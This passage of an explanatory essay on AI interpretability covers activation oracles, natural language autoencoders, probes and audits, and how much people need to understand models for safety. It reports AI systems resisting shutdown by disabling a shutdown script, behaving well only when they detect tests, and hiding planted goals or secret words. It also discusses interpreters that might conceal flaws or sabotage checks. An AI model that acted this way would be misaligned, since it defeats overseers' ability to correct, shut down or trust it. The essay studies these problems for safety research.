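| Replacing an activation | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen) |
| Replacing an activation | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama) |
| Removing a hint | Llama | 18.2 | 33.1 (Qwen) |
| Removing a hint | Qwen | 62.7 | 14.6 (Llama) |

The copy usually did better, but Qwen was so much better at the task with hints that it predicted Llama's answers more accurately than Llama's own copy did. The copy's advantage may come largely from sharing the original's internal format. A Llama model almost nine times larger scored only 12.6 on the first task, but 33.8 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. An interpreter does not have to be a copy to do well. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a decoder built from a small Qwen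 model outperformed existing interpreters at reading the activations of larger models.

Predicting the effect of a change inside a model is one test of understanding it. The trained copy can do this to some degree, but a person who asks the copy a question gets only the prediction.

### Plain-language answers

Activation oracles are interpreters that accept any question about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples. Some asked about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after a given point. The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues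 acknowledge that oracles don't show how they reached their answers or what mechanism produced the behaviour. Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

With a natural language autoencoder, the user doesn't need to think of a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser writes a short text z about an activation h, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

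$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

The finished systems' reconstructions, R(z), recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A reconstruction can score well on this measure even if the text is unreadable or false. The text stays readable mainly because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain summary of the work, contrasts these readable explanations with the outputs of the company's earlier tools, which trained researchers had to interpret carefully. Anyone can read an explanation that Claude plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit". To test it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the text, then turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to Claude's own activations changed the rhyme to "mouse"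 or "house" about half the time. The explanation had evidently captured something that affects what Claude writes.

### Catching invented answers

An AI interpreter's answer may be fluent but invented. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an oracle that was asked about a model working out how to arrange plates. The oracle replied that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". The post also reports that about half of the oracle's answers were vague enough to fit almost any problem.

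Even a correct answer from an oracle may not come from the model's internal state. The oracle learns to reconstruct nearby text, so it may only be paraphrasing what the model has just processed. It is also a language model, and may have learned the answer in its own training.

The post describes a test for paraphrasing in which the same neutral phrases were inserted into a model's reasoning about two versions of a problem, one complete and one missing essential information. The oracle therefore read from identical words while the model's state differed. In 53 of 54 cases, it gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data chosen to discourage paraphrasing, which improved results modestly.

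Autoencoders also produce unfounded claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. For a sentence about a singer's real name, one explanation gave three different names, all wrong. Yet an AI judge given only the explanations picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

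These results are compatible because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. It can infer from a wrong name, for example, that the text is about somebody's name. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved during training. They limited the increase by rewarding explanations for narrowing the range of possible activations rather than for recovering a single one. A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's internal state, for example if it describes what the model predicts will come next, but that is much harder to check.

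According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. They also tested whether the two copies were using a private code. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

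None of these checks rules out that an explanation reflects the verbaliser's own knowledge instead of what the model is doing, a possibility that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses. Secret words are a better test, because the model never writes them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to models that had since learned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations included the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is good evidence that they reveal what a model conceals, though a secret word is a fact about the model and not a reason for its behaviour.

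### From answers to predictions

An explanation of why a model did something should help readers predict what the model would have done under other conditions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts because the variable names "max" and "min" misled it. When the researchers renamed the variables "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

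Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this one would change a model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an autoencoder or a dictionary of features. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

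The reader in this experiment was an AI system that may already have been good at guessing from the conversation alone. A person might have gained more from the tools, or been misled by them more easily. The tools do help AI agents investigate models with planted secrets. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents using an autoencoder could find the root cause of a model's deliberately trained misbehaviour without access to its training data.

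Researchers have also used autoencoders to find the real causes of a model's behaviour, but only with further work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a Russian speaker, despite the English question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, which explained the behaviour.

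Controlled studies with people have mostly used much simpler models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to predict a formula's estimates of New York apartment prices. Participants did best when they could see the formula and it used only two facts about the apartment. But those who could see the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

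*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether several kinds of explanation helped people predict a classifier's output. Only a few did, and only in some settings. People's ratings of the explanations did not show which ones had helped. If this also holds for AI interpreters, users may find an answer illuminating without learning anything from it.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

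The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero had compared a good line of play with a worse one. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that consistently separated the better lines from the worse. Most of these directions would be useless for teaching, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which didn't choose the right moves, could learn the concept. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved on new ones. The second filter kept concepts that were typical of AlphaZero's games but not of games between people.

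The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the selected concepts. They then studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the continuations it had considered. Finally, they solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four improved:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 33% | 58% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 38% | 44% |

Each test had only about 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement amounts to one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

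If the improvement is real, the grandmasters did more than memorise answers, because the final positions were new to them. They had apparently begun to recognise when a concept applied, which is part of understanding it. They learned this from examples alone, without names or written explanations of the concepts. The scores can't show whether they understood why the moves were good.

In the experiment, the grandmasters learned about chess rather than about AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster could learn every chess concept that AlphaZero uses and still not know how its layers compute a move. Grandmasters have also spent decades building knowledge that a new chess idea can fit into, and nobody has comparable experience with the internal features of a language model.

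### New words and patient teachers

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts, just as they coin words for new ideas of their own. A good word would be detailed enough to be useful and general enough to apply in many situations.

Researchers create one by adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only the vector that represents it. The training examples show the model how to respond when the word appears in a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes repeated answers more varied. Both words express ideas that people already had, so they show that people can teach a model a word. Teaching people a word for one of the model's own concepts is harder. People would need enough examples to learn when the word applies, as the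 grandmasters did, and a complete account might require a great many of these words.

Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, proposed with other colleagues in 2025 that the model should do the teaching. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user over many turns, estimates what the user knows and has misunderstood, and uses that estimate to choose its next explanation or example. The user gradually comes to understand the model better. A grandmaster and a beginner would get different lessons on the same concept. The teaching succeeds only if the user learns something, which would make the user's understanding the explicit goal.

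Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may sacrifice completeness, and that it is less suited to high-stakes safety work because it depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could use its knowledge of the user to teach something false more persuasively. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the lesson, so two people will rarely receive the same one. Steinhardt suggests training an interpreter with another language model in place of the person, which would be much cheaper. But an explanation that helps a language model could be too long or too strange for a person to learn from.

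## Which safety tasks need a person to understand the model?

An AI interpreter may understand a model better than it can explain the model to anyone. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Some safety tasks require a person to understand part of the model, but for others it is enough that a program or an AI system does, as long as people have good reason to trust that program or system.

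### Finding the cause of a known fault

In a test at Google DeepMind, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. It was solving a series of maths problems, and its prompt included a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes Gemini disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they found the cause by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

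The researchers needed to understand one episode well enough to change the outcome, and did so without looking inside the model. But people still had to understand the explanation, because they had to decide what to do about it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be scheming or merely confused, and Nanda doesn't expect a proper response unless investigators can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

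An explanation of one model's behaviour may not apply to another. For example, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Chains of thought are also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators will therefore have to rely more on what happens inside models. A complete account would help them, and they would need to read only the part about the fault.

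### Checking for one named problem

A probe is a simple test for a single piece of information in a model's activations. In its most basic form it computes

$$s = w \cdot a + b,$$

where a is the vector of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. If s is positive, the probe raises an alarm.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, Nanda described using probes to detect harmful requests. Some requests included a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to help when it should refuse. The model often did help, but its activations still contained a signal that the request was harmful. The jailbreak had stopped that signal from leading to a refusal. A probe can detect the signal directly, and it needs little enough compute to run on every prompt.

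People who use a probe mainly need to know how often it is right. Suppose it correctly classifies 99.9% of harmful prompts and 99.9% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million prompts, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to read the flagged prompts to sort them, but they wouldn't need to understand the model.

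However, accuracy in a test can be misleading. Nanda pointed out that attackers had not had much chance to try evading probes. Understanding why a probe works would help people guess which tricks might defeat it, although they could also find some by trial and error.

### Ruling out every hidden problem

Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most of the teams succeeded, and the winners used a sparse autoencoder. The exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that the teams had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could help a lot. The teams could also stop once they had found the goal, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and so can't tell when to stop.

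An audit that finds nothing is still useful evidence. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden problem, and that the audit would find such a problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a problem falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The 90% would have to come from audits of models with planted problems, though, and real ones might be harder to find.

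The hidden-structure objection to layered accounts implies that a person would need the detail of the whole model to rule out every problem. Only a program could check that much detail, and people would then have to understand exactly what it had ruled out. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doubts that anything else can. He compares such a guarantee to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

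### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Users will put a model into situations that its developers never tested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that looking inside the model has a unique advantage here, because people could in principle work out what it would do in a situation they can't create. Similarly, someone who opens a clockwork watch can see a weak part that is about to fail, even if the watch still ticks normally.

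Developers find it hard to create a test that the model doesn't recognise as a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing tests. The researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

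They did this with very little understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, which also makes the 8% harder to interpret. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that the subtracted difference might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it appeared to reveal. They don't think this happened, but a mechanistic account could show whether it did.

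A program can make predictions about specified conditions, as ARC's estimator would, but someone still has to think of the conditions. People who understand a mechanism can sometimes see where it will fail, as OpenAI's researchers did with their bracket circuit. An AI system that had read a complete account would probably notice more such cases than any person, but people would have to trust it to report them.

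### Deciding on a release and answering for it

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), hopes that developers will one day give their most capable models a "brain scan" for problems such as lying and power-seeking. A release committee might receive results for a new model in which an audit found no hidden goals, and the rate of misbehaviour was 0% in ordinary tests but 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

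The committee members need to know what each test measures, what it could miss, and why the two rates differ, but they don't need to know the model's circuits. If they wrongly treat the 8% as a side effect of the intervention, they will release a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that somebody is checking. Specialists can explain the evidence, but the committee has to understand it well enough to ask the right questions.

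People who answer for a decision also have to give reasons that others can challenge. "The interpreter found nothing" is a poor reason unless the committee can explain why relying on the interpreter was sensible. Outsiders need access to the evidence too. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, discusses Amodei's September 2026 essay on why companies should have outside evaluators working within them. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A complete account would leave nothing out, but since nobody could read it all, whoever chose the pages for the committee would have much the same power.

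### How much understanding to aim for

Working out the algorithm in the modular-addition network encouraged Nanda to hope that researchers might understand everything important in a language model. By 2025 he and his team at DeepMind had given up that aim. They now choose problems that matter for safety and judge their methods by whether they help solve them, for example by revealing a hidden goal. They regard full reverse engineering as "one bet among several".

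The team's reasons include the large errors that feature dictionaries still leave, self-repair that makes experiments hard to interpret, and models that now act over many steps, using tools and long chains of thought. In the Sonnet case, the best method needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, much of which it is content to leave unexplained. That seems reasonable for finding the cause of a fault or checking for a specific problem. It is riskier for ruling out hidden problems, because the tail could contain a rare but dangerous rule.

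One reader of the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that full understanding is still worth a large bet. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but a debugger shows them the program's state as it runs and often reveals at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a similar benefit from understanding models. Understanding would also help people judge how long a safety method will keep working. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works has no idea when it will break again, and people who rely on a safety method without knowing why it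 works have the same problem. Future AI systems may be very different from today's, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

A reader of Gao's post adds that developers who train a model not to trigger a detector may only teach it to hide the signal. If they understood the fault, they could correct it at its source. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the company's work on readable models "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that it is far from explaining the most powerful models.

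Amodei's stated goal falls between these positions. In April 2025 he wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would take much more than a few probes but less than a complete account. In January 2026 he described looking inside models as one of several independent safeguards, alongside better training and monitoring. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to DeepMind's approach. Lindsey writes that full understanding used to be the team's main long-term aim, but that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating incidents.

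Much of this disagreement is about whether researchers can obtain complete accounts. If AI systems could produce them easily, most of the DeepMind team's objections would no longer apply, and the team says it would welcome even a very complex method that was shown to work. People would still disagree about who has to understand the accounts. ARC would accept an algorithm reading them. Gao's debugger could be equally useful to a person or to an AI system that fixes models without human help.

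### Depending on the systems people want to check

If people rely on AI systems to understand a model, they depend on the kind of system they wanted to check. An AI interpreter with the same flaw as the model might overlook or conceal that flaw. People could examine the interpreter's internals, but they would then need another account and another interpreter to read it. A copy of the model is often the most accurate interpreter, but it is also the most likely to share the model's flaws.

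One remedy is to use several interpreters from different developers. If two interpreters each miss 10% of problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of problems will get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the problems that the first misses, 8% will get past both. Interpreters may share mistakes because, according to Amodei, AI companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models. An outside interpreter may not stay independent either. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about a possible acquisition or partnership.

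Nanda suggests that developers might build trust in stages. If they checked an early system thoroughly enough to be confident that it wasn't sabotaging them, it could help them check the next one. He is unsure whether this would work, and a flaw they missed early on could affect every later check.

People don't need to trust an interpreter if a small program can check its answer. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude helped find the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Nobody has to trust Claude about either version, because anyone can run the proof checker. An interpreter could support some claims about a model in the same way, such as the claim that it reaches a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of inputs. This doesn't work for a claim that the model is honest, unless someone first defines honesty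 precisely enough for a program to check.

People can also check parts of the interpreter's work themselves. If 1% of the pages in an account were wrong, a person who checked 300 random pages would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That is a good way to catch a careless interpreter. But if an interpreter falsified a single page of the 720-million-page account of Kimi K2, the same check would have about a one in 2.4 million chance of finding it.

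Spot checks are more effective when people can test an answer by experiment. If an interpreter had attributed Gemini's behaviour to conflicting instructions, the researchers could have checked this by changing the prompt, without trusting the interpreter. No single experiment can confirm that a model has no hidden problems. The closest substitute is to plant problems in some models and see whether the interpreter reports them. But an interpreter might recognise that it was being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did, and be honest only when it expected people to know the answer.
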